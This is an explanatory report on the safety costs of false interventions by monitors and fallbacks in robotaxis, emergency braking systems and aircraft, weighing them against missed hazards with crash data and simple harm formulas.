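Hard braking can also injure people inside the car without a collision. In August 2026, TechCrunch reviewed reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator, about injuries to test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* put the total at "upwards of 20", including sprains, back pain and whiplash. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reported at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025.

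BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* gives more detail on the same review. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. In Phoenix, a vehicle braked without explanation and its driver was off work for over 150 days. Hard braking also had no clear reason in at least two more cases. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist.

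BGR also mentions "nogo" events, in which the vehicle stopped suddenly because an internal problem had shut down its autonomous systems. These resemble a monitor triggering a fallback, although the trigger was not a hazard on the road. A fallback that only stops the car can hurt the people inside even if it works as designed.

Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Both points are relevant. The injury total can't be used to calculate a rate of injury per false intervention, because it includes swerves and, in Waymo's case, incidents at service depots, and because some of the braking may have prevented a crash. But it does show that collision statistics leave out some of the harm, including at least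 one injury that kept someone off work for months.

### How often other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind

If unnecessary braking were common and dangerous, other drivers might run into driverless cars more often than into ordinary ones. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that has not yet completed peer review, compared how often other drivers ran into Waymo's cars and into ordinary ones.

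The comparison was difficult mainly because robotaxi companies reported many tiny bumps that a human driver would never report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They compared these with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways because driverless Waymos did not yet use them.

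In two-vehicle crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, or 0.26 times per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 0.43, so Waymo's was 40% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the data are just compatible with no difference. They make it unlikely that Waymo's braking causes a large overall increase in rear-end crashes. They don't show whether unnecessary braking caused some of the 13, because Waymo's total could still be lower if its cars avoided other kinds of rear-end crash.

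Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. This low rate helps explain the common observation that most rear-end crashes involving driverless cars are caused by the other driver. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that gets hit, so across all human drivers the two rates are equal. Waymos, however, were hit from behind 6.5 times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. This imbalance mostly reflects how seldom Waymos hit other vehicles, though it could look like evidence of erratic braking.

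Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the automated vehicle could have been the main contributor to each crash. Across all companies, with and without safety drivers, their answer was yes or maybe for seven of 53 rear-end crashes. The automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in three of the 53, so in at least four crashes it was the one hit but may have been mainly responsible. They didn't report how many of these involved unnecessary braking, and the crash descriptions came from the companies, often with parts blacked out.

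The rear-end figures also leave out the crashes that matter most in the Zoox case. Teoh and colleagues put crashes involving motorcyclists and cyclists in separate categories, even when the rider hit the car from behind. Driverless Waymos had one qualifying crash with a motorcyclist and three with cyclists, too few for a useful comparison with human drivers. A low rate of rear-end crashes with other cars therefore doesn't show that a driverless car is safe for motorcyclists and cyclists riding behind it.

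More recent crashes suggest that phantom braking contributes to few of Waymo's serious rear-end collisions. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026), a journalist's review of Waymo's crash reports, covers 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so phantom braking is an unlikely explanation. Thirteen involved a moving Waymo, and six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle.

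Understanding AI identified two rear-end crashes that may have followed phantom braking. In one, a Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In the other, the car started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason. The fleet probably drove at least 100 million miles in that period, so the rate is roughly one crash of this kind per 50 million miles. Because this estimate rests on only two uncertain cases, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

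One of the 48 crashes was fatal. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned into a parking lot, and was thrown in front of another car. The turn gave the Waymo an ordinary reason to slow down, so this crash is not evidence of a false intervention. It shows how much worse a rear-end collision can be for a motorcyclist than for someone in a car.

### Emergency braking in ordinary cars and trucks

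Automatic emergency braking is a clearer example of a monitor than most robotaxi software, because a human drives and the system monitors. NHTSA's investigations of false interventions by these systems have covered far more vehicles than Cruise and Zoox ever operated.

The largest of these investigations concerns Honda's CR-V and Accord. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall request. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* reported that the investigation covers 2.99 million vehicles. Across all sources, NHTSA (2024) counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the alleged defect. Of the 1,294 complaints drivers sent directly to NHTSA, 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury.

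Honda suggested that some customers didn't adequately understand the system and its limits, but many drivers said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Neither account shows whether the interventions were false, because a driver may not have noticed a real hazard and a dealer can't easily recreate the traffic that triggered the system.

NHTSA also opened an engineering analysis of two other Honda models, the Insight and the Passport, after reviewing reports on 475 vehicles. Three of those reports alleged a crash, and two alleged an injury.

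False braking by a heavy truck can be especially dangerous on a motorway, where a stopped truck blocks a lane of fast traffic. In October 2025, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks made by Daimler. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 347 reports, including 24 of crashes, 13 of injuries and one of a death. NHTSA has not established that false braking caused the crashes, injuries or death.

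Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. By the formula above, a driver 1.5 seconds behind then loses only 3.4 metres of the gap. But when NHTSA opened the investigation in 2023, it described complaints ranging from a momentary touch of the brakes to a complete stop in the lane. If the truck stopped completely from 25 m/s (56 mph), the same driver would lose 37.5 metres. The typical event could therefore be almost harmless while a few rare ones cause most of the crashes, and the average speed loss would not show this.

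On the same truck models, the three versions of Daimler's own emergency-braking system that NHTSA examined failed at similar rates, while a system called OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims. This suggests that false braking depends heavily on how engineers design and tune the system. But a system can also brake falsely less often because it misses more real hazards, and the rate of claims doesn't measure missed hazards.

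The Daimler investigation was still open on 27 April 2026, when NHTSA (2026) sent the company a request for information. The request included any requirements on the false-positive rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of real hazards a system catches against the share of harmless situations in which it raises a false alarm, as its threshold changes.

### The crashes that emergency braking prevents

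Emergency braking also prevents many crashes. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with both warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, and crashes of this kind that injured someone were 56% less frequent. But other vehicles hit the equipped cars from behind 20% more often.

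Suppose that, without the technology, a group of cars would hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times, and that with it the numbers would be 50 and 120. The technology would prevent five crashes for every two it added, and the total would fall by 15%. Some of the added crashes may not come from false interventions, because a car that brakes hard for a real obstacle also gives the driver behind little time to react.

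A rough calculation for the Hondas shows how much complaint data might miss. If each of the 2.99 million cars drives 12,000 miles a year, they cover about 36 billion miles. At the human rate of 0.43 per million miles from Teoh and colleagues, they would run into the vehicle ahead about 15,400 times a year without emergency braking. Halving that number would prevent about 7,700 crashes, while a 20% rise in how often they are hit from behind would add about 3,100. These are only rough estimates, because the rates come from different places and periods and the Honda system may perform better or worse than those in Cicchino's study.

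Even so, 3,100 extra crashes a year is far more than the 47 that NHTSA counted over several years. Perhaps most of the extra crashes follow braking for real hazards, or perhaps drivers rarely report crashes that follow false braking, especially when the police blame the driver behind. We can't tell from complaint counts which explanation is right, so a small number of reported crashes is weak evidence that false braking is rare.

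On these figures, emergency braking still prevents more than twice as many crashes as it adds. But manufacturers designed these systems to brake late and seldom, for the reasons Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave. Cicchino's results can't show whether a monitor that intervenes earlier would also prevent more crashes than it adds.

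## What if the intervention is a hand-over, a stop or an aircraft manoeuvre?

A safety envelope helps only if the fallback is safer than whatever the doer was about to do. When the intervention is false, any risk in the fallback brings no benefit. Hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Other fallbacks hand control to a person, leave the car standing in the road, take a whole fleet out of service or push an aircraft's nose down. Each is safe in some circumstances and dangerous in others, and a false intervention can happen in either.

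### Handing over to someone who isn't watching

In a hand-over, also called a disengagement, the automation signals a person to take over driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long people take to respond. The mean was 2.7 seconds, but means in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

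A false hand-over isn't urgent, so the best guide to it is an experiment in which drivers took over when nothing was wrong. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 mph and asked them to resume control. When the drivers had been reading, the median time to take over was about 6 seconds and the slowest took about 21. Even among drivers with nothing else to do, the slowest took almost 26.

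Drivers who take back the wheel can drive poorly at first. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave distracted drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. The drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but handled the situation worse. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Both studies used simulators, and the participants knew they were being tested, so a commuter who has not touched the wheel for an hour could well be slower.

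The danger of a false hand-over depends mostly on what the car does before the driver takes over. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the centre of a lane 3.6 metres wide, travelling at 30 m/s around a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre. If the automation stops steering and the car goes straight on, it drifts 0.45*t*² metres sideways in *t* seconds. It starts to cross the edge of the lane after 1.4 seconds, long before a typical driver who is reading has looked up. The road was clear and the doer was driving well, so the hand-over created the only danger. If the automation keeps steering until the driver takes over, the same false hand-over does little more than interrupt the driver's reading.

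That solution is awkward for the safety case. The monitor requests a hand-over because the doer may no longer be reliable, so the safety case can't rely on the doer to drive for another six or 20 seconds. A separate trusted component has to keep the car in its lane and away from other vehicles. The safety of the hand-over also depends on how safely that component can stop the car if the driver never responds.

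### Handing over to someone in an office

A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so its software requests advice from remote staff. Their advice is less useful at high speed. On KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins of The Verge pointed out that delay in the connection becomes a big problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed travels 31 metres every second.

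In the city, a car can usually stop and wait for help, but this works badly if hundreds of cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked a person to confirm the choice first, a precaution from the company's early deployment. The requests piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

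Many of these requests were probably false interventions, since the cars could already handle dark signals. On an ordinary day nobody would have noticed them. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's whole fleet, which had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut. If every car asked one question an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, about 21 of the 70 people would be busy. If 500 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait four minutes for an answer. (The question rate, the answer time and the 500 cars are invented.) A fallback that works well for one car can fail for a fleet, because the same event can trigger it in many cars at once.

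Accounts of that night differ. Waymo blamed the backlog, while CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Both may be true, but extra staff would help only with the backlog. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one.

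### Stopping in the wrong place

A stopped car can't run into anything, but stopping can still create risk. Although NHTSA found no crash or injury in the Cruise immobilisations it reviewed, it concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stops and how easily others can detect it. Hazard lights that come on automatically make the vehicle easier to detect.

Where a car stops matters so much because stopping distance rises steeply with speed. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 120 metres from 30 m/s. If a bend limits the driver's view to 60 metres, a stopped car just beyond it is therefore easy to avoid on a city street but very hard to avoid on a motorway. Cruise's record came from city driving, so it is weak evidence of how safe stops are at motorway speeds.

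Crash counts also leave out the people a stopped car delays. Fortune (2025) reported that during the power cut, some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other cars to swerve around them. City officials counted 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections. Even if all 63 happened at dark signals, that would be fewer than one per hundred signals crossed, but the true number of stops may be higher. According to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), Waymo's lawyer declined to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled and called the figure a trade secret.

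Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said that stalled Waymos had kept emergency vehicles from reaching the burning substation. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* describes a video from around the time of a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, which shows a Waymo blocking an ambulance near the scene. Neither report shows that the delay made anyone's injuries worse or that a monitor's false alarm stopped the cars.

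At least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis also stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In November, Waymos again caused traffic jams in San Francisco, this time because they could not get through flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. After the power cut, Philip Koopman, whose work on doer/checker designs appears earlier, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. His comments appear in a Reuters story carried by Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

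### Pulling over after a crash

Where stopping in a traffic lane is risky, pulling over first might be safer, but it can also cause harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. The robotaxi then pulled over, which made her injuries much worse. This was not a false alarm, since the robotaxi had hit someone.

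The robotaxi stopped at first, but Fortune (2024) reports that its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision to several errors: the software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. With correct information, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

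Pulling over requires more information than stopping. The software has to know where the kerb is, whether the way there is clear and whether anyone is under or beside the car, and this information is especially likely to be wrong just after a collision. Staying put is better when someone may be trapped under the car, but pulling over is better when an ambulance needs the lane. No single default is right for both cases, so a safe fallback depends on the same perception whose failures it is meant to cover.

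### Taking the fleet off the road

An operator can avoid a bad stop by not sending the car out, as Waymo did repeatedly in 2026. Managers made these decisions, often based on weather forecasts, so they aren't interventions by an onboard monitor. But they follow the same logic, in that someone sets a limit on where the system may operate and withdraws the system when conditions might exceed that limit.

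The flood restrictions followed a real failure in San Antonio on 20 April. An empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed, and the water swept it into a creek. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, but did not make them better at judging water.

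That wasn't enough to prevent a repeat in May, when a storm in Atlanta left another empty Waymo stuck in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* reports that the company then suspended service in Atlanta and, because of forecasts alone, in its four Texas cities. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) adds Nashville to the list. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo also paused service across the Bay Area in November, ahead of storms and unusually high tides.

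NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May in which Waymos entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. In the seven Bay Area cases, the cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Where the second explanation applies, the car entered the construction zone because it was trying to avoid another hazard.

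Waymo stopped freeway trips in May. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reports that it began to restore them in late July. The fixes did not prevent further incidents, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars had entered an active closure near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

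These withdrawals were responses to real hazards, but most of the trips they cancelled would have been safe. Suppose a city's robotaxis make 10,000 trips a day and a storm would put 20 of them on flooded streets. A one-day pause prevents those 20 dangerous trips and cancels 9,980 safe ones, so 99.8% of the cancellations are false by outcome. If the storm misses the city, all 10,000 are. The pause may still be the right decision, because nobody knows in advance which 20 trips to cancel and a passenger could drown on one of them. Better judgement in the car could make it possible to cancel only those 20.

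A pause is physically the gentlest fallback here. No car brakes suddenly or blocks an intersection, if the operator acts before the cars get stuck. But a pause reduces the availability of every car at once, and it may also move some risk elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing the freeways could change the routes, length and price of trips. A longer trip on city streets means more time among pedestrians and cyclists, and a passenger who gives up on the robotaxi may drive instead. During the Bay Area storms, this switch to driving was probably less common, because the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

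### Pushing an aircraft's nose down

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for help, so its protective systems have to manoeuvre. A manoeuvre that would save the aircraft from a real danger can hurt people when faulty data triggers it unnecessarily.

One such danger is a stall, in which a wing loses much of its lift because its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. On the Airbus A330, the flight computers lower the nose if this angle becomes too large. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air-data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down.

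The command lasted less than two seconds. Investigators quoted by FlightGlobal found that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down came nearly three minutes later. In all, 119 people were injured, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011).

The other two air-data units worked correctly throughout, as the ATSB noted in an interim report, so the aircraft had enough good data to reject the bad. The weakness was in how the computers filtered spikes. When a value jumped, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived just as that period ended, it could get through. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related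 A340s. The invented car monitor with a one-in-a-million error rate, which braked needlessly every 28 hours, would intervene falsely about a million times as often. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it was clearly very low, and it needed to be, because one brief false intervention injured more than a hundred people.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false trigger killed people. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It took that angle from one sensor at a time. If the reading was still high five seconds after a pilot countered it with the trim switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

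Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. Ethiopian and American investigators both found that false sensor readings also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. They disagree about why that sensor failed and how much the crew's actions contributed.

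Experts dispute whether MCAS counts as envelope protection. Boeing described it as a way to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, while many news reports called it an anti-stall system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, could not rule out that MCAS and related functions served as stall protection. The answer affects which certification rules should have applied, but it changes little about false interventions because MCAS was structured like a monitor. It compared a measurement with a limit and overrode the pilots' control of the aircraft.

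Boeing had relied on the pilots to counter a false MCAS activation, so the design was a hand-over as well as a manoeuvre. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about crews' responses were wrong, although they matched industry guidance at the time. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the nose-down movement without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, which real crews faced while diagnosing the problem.

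The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and reached Jakarta. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit, and a safety case can't rely on a fallback that depends on that kind of help.

### When a fallback may be treated as safe

The most direct test of a fallback is to imagine it triggering for no reason at the worst moment in normal use. A stop passes on a quiet street with good visibility but fails just past a motorway bend. A hand-over passes if a trustworthy system keeps driving until the person is ready. Pulling over passes only if the car can reliably detect whether anyone is in the way, including underneath it.

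The fallback also has to work when the data that triggered it are wrong. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, for example, compares two sensors, activates only once for each apparent rise in the angle of attack and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. Only the comparison makes a false intervention less likely, while the other two changes limit the damage if one still happens.

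For a fleet, the test has to cover hundreds of cars stopping at once while the mobile network is down and ambulances are on the road. An assessor can learn almost nothing about that situation from one car stopping in a test area.

No fallback is completely safe, so an assessor also needs to know how often the monitor triggers it falsely. Suppose a monitor stops a car unnecessarily once every 10,000 hours. If one in 1,000 of these stops injures someone on city streets, they cause one injury per 10 million hours of city driving. If one in ten injures someone on freeways, they cause one injury per 100,000 hours of freeway driving. Even though the monitor's error rate is the same, a car on the freeway needs either a different fallback or far fewer false alarms.

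## How should false interventions be weighed against missed hazards?

An engineer can almost always make a monitor intervene less often by raising the threshold at which it acts, but the monitor will then miss more real hazards. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common hazards are and how much harm each kind of error does. By a rough estimate for a robotaxi, one missed hazard can do more harm than hundreds of false interventions. For a robot arm whose failures only waste time, a monitor can do more harm than good by interrupting as few as 3% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

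### One threshold, many operating points

Suppose a monitor estimates how hard a car would have to brake to avoid hitting whatever is ahead, and intervenes when the estimate passes a threshold. In this invented example, every 100,000 miles the car meets one real hazard and 1,000 harmless situations that look a little like one, such as a car ahead braking briefly before it turns off. The estimates average 6 m/s² for real hazards and 2 m/s² for harmless situations. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.86 m/s², so a few harmless situations get higher estimates than a few real hazards.

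| Threshold | Hazards missed | False interventions per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.02% | 122 |
| 3.5 m/s² | 0.2% | 41 |
| 4 m/s² | 1% | 10 |
| 4.5 m/s² | 4% | 1.8 |
| 5 m/s² | 12% | 0.2 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that a threshold produces. The rows trace the receiver operating characteristic curve that NHTSA requested from Daimler. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along this curve, so lowering one error rate raises the other.

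Better discrimination between hazards and harmless situations can reduce both missed hazards and false interventions. If a better radar reduced the standard deviation to 0.7 m/s², a monitor with a threshold of 4 m/s² would miss 0.2% of hazards instead of 1%, and would intervene falsely about twice per 100,000 miles instead of ten times. A company that reports fewer false interventions without reporting missed hazards may have improved the monitor or just raised the threshold.

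*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a test of a monitor for software agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. The monitor raises an alarm when an agent keeps repeating the same steps. At a high threshold, it made no false alarms in the test but caught only 11.3% of failing runs. At a lower one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers, and the paper recommends the high one for resetting an agent automatically and the lower one for alerting a person.

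### Why most interventions can be false

With a threshold of 4 m/s², the invented monitor catches 99% of hazards and intervenes falsely once every 10,000 miles. Over a million miles, it catches 9.9 of 10 hazards and makes 100 false interventions, so only 9% of its interventions are justified. It is still very accurate, with one false intervention per 12 million checks if it checks ten times a second and the car averages 30 mph. Most of its interventions are false because harmless situations outnumber hazards by 1,000 to one.

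Improving the doer lowers the proportion of interventions that are justified. If the planner becomes ten times safer, the car meets one hazard per million miles. The unchanged monitor still makes 100 false interventions in that distance, so only about 1% of its interventions are justified. To get back to 9%, engineers would have to cut false interventions to one per 100,000 miles.

This calculation assumes the monitor still catches 99% of the remaining hazards. That may be optimistic, because a better planner might eliminate mainly the hazards the monitor was good at catching. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this possibility in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive and ran each through the same 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the trips with a monitor that detected obstacles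 by lidar and could brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

In ordinary traffic without the monitor, the second version of the network crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and the fifth crashed 0.29 times, a 42% improvement. But the monitor prevented only 57% of the fifth version's crashes, compared with 76% of the second's, so with the monitor on, the fifth version crashed slightly more often (0.125 times per kilometre against 0.120). The result was worst with twice as many other vehicles on the road, where the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor but 18% more with it.

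An engineer who measured the monitor's success with the second version and assumed it would be the same with the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic settings. The actual average was 0.174.

These cars were far more dangerous than any real product, so the numbers don't carry over to public roads. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that the effect can happen and don't claim that it is common. The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the network, but the test couldn't show harm from false interventions because the monitor could brake only when a crash was about to happen. Even so, the result means developers can't assume an unchanged monitor stays as effective after they retrain the planner. They have to test the two together again, which removes part of the saving that made safety envelopes attractive.

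### Adding up the harm

A monitor whose interventions are 99% false may still be worth having, just as a smoke alarm is. To find out, we can add the harm from both kinds of error:

R = h·m·s + f·q

The symbols mean:

- R is the total harm per mile, here counted in injuries.
- h is the number of hazards per mile.
- m is the probability that the monitor misses a hazard.
- s is the average harm from a missed hazard.
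- f is the number of false interventions per mile.
- q is the average harm from a false intervention.

The Cruise investigation recorded four injuries in 7,632 hard-braking events, which puts q at roughly 1 in 1,900. If we assume that one in five missed hazards injures someone, s/q is about 380, so about 380 false interventions would do as much harm as one missed hazard.

For the hypothetical monitor with a threshold of 4 m/s², misses cause one injury per 50 million miles and false interventions cause one per 19 million. Together they cause about one per 14 million miles. Without the monitor, the same car would injure someone every 500,000 miles. The monitor therefore reduces injuries by 96%, even though most of the remaining injuries come from its false interventions.

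The ratio of 380 also helps to choose the threshold. Raising the threshold makes the car safer if it avoids more than 380 false interventions for each extra missed hazard. Going from 3.5 to 4 m/s² makes the car safer because it avoids about 3,700 per extra miss, but going from 4 to 4.5 m/s² makes it more dangerous because it avoids only about 270. Total harm is lowest at about 4.2 m/s².

If the planner becomes ten times safer, there are fewer hazards to miss. Raising the monitor's threshold from 4 to 4.5 m/s² then avoids about 2,700 false interventions per extra missed hazard and reduces total injuries by about two-thirds. A monitor that intervenes less can therefore be safer when hazards are rare. This assumes the remaining hazards are as easy to detect as before, which they were not in the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues.

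Usefulness usually limits false interventions more strictly than safety does. With one hazard per 100,000 miles, false interventions would cause as many injuries as the monitor prevents if they occurred about every 265 miles. If an average trip is five miles, that is one needless hard stop every 53 trips. Passengers would probably complain and the operator would adjust the monitor long before false interventions became that frequent.

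This order can reverse if the planner is extremely safe. With one hazard per 10 million miles, the break-even rate is one false intervention every 26,500 miles, a rate so low that many passengers might never notice it. The invented monitor, which intervenes falsely every 10,000 miles, would then injure more people than it protected.

All these conclusions depend on uncertain inputs. With only four injuries, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about one per 750 events to one per 7,000, so the ratio could be between about 150 and 1,400 rather than 380. If only a tenth of the hard-braking events were unnecessary and all four injuries followed those, the ratio would fall to 38. On a motorway, q could be much higher than in Cruise's city traffic.

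Counting injuries also treats a sprained neck and a death as equal. An assessor can give them different weights, but a single total still doesn't show who gets hurt. A missed hazard might injure a pedestrian in front of the car, while a false intervention mostly endangers a motorcyclist behind it. If engineers raise the threshold for intervening, the total may fall while pedestrians become less safe.

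### Measuring lost usefulness as well

The formula for R leaves out everything that a false intervention costs apart from injuries. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that count safety and usefulness separately. Each compares what happens after a perception system produces an output, such as a list of pedestrians in a camera image. S is a safety score for everything that follows, and M is a score for progress on the task:

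Safety Gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)

Residual Hazard = average of (S with perfect perception − S with the monitor)

Availability Cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard the system would have without a monitor. If S counts injuries and a car with perfect perception would cause none, Residual Hazard equals R. Safety Gain is then h·(1 − m)·s − f·q, the injuries the monitor prevents minus the ones it causes, so it can be negative.

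In one test, Guerin and colleagues simulated a car driving down a city street as a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The car stopped if its camera system detected someone in its path. A monitor also stopped it if the image had too little contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels in the image, and scored the monitor in two ways.

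| What counts as a hazard | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detection error that the monitor fails to flag | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard and barely reduced availability when scored on detection errors. In the simulated drives, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the share of time the car spent moving by 80 percentage points. The simulation exaggerates this loss, because a stopped car never set off again. It also understates the harm from false stops, because the car could stop instantly and the safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian. Still, a monitor that seems to have little effect on availability when scored image by image can clearly reduce it a great deal when a single alarm ends the trip.

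A test of a drone looking for an emergency landing site shows how false interventions can directly reduce safety. The monitor rejects sites it classifies as dangerous, and if it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 when scored on whether it caught unsafe sites, but only 0.108 when scored on where the drone would actually land. In some images, the gain on the second measure was negative because the monitor had rejected a good site.

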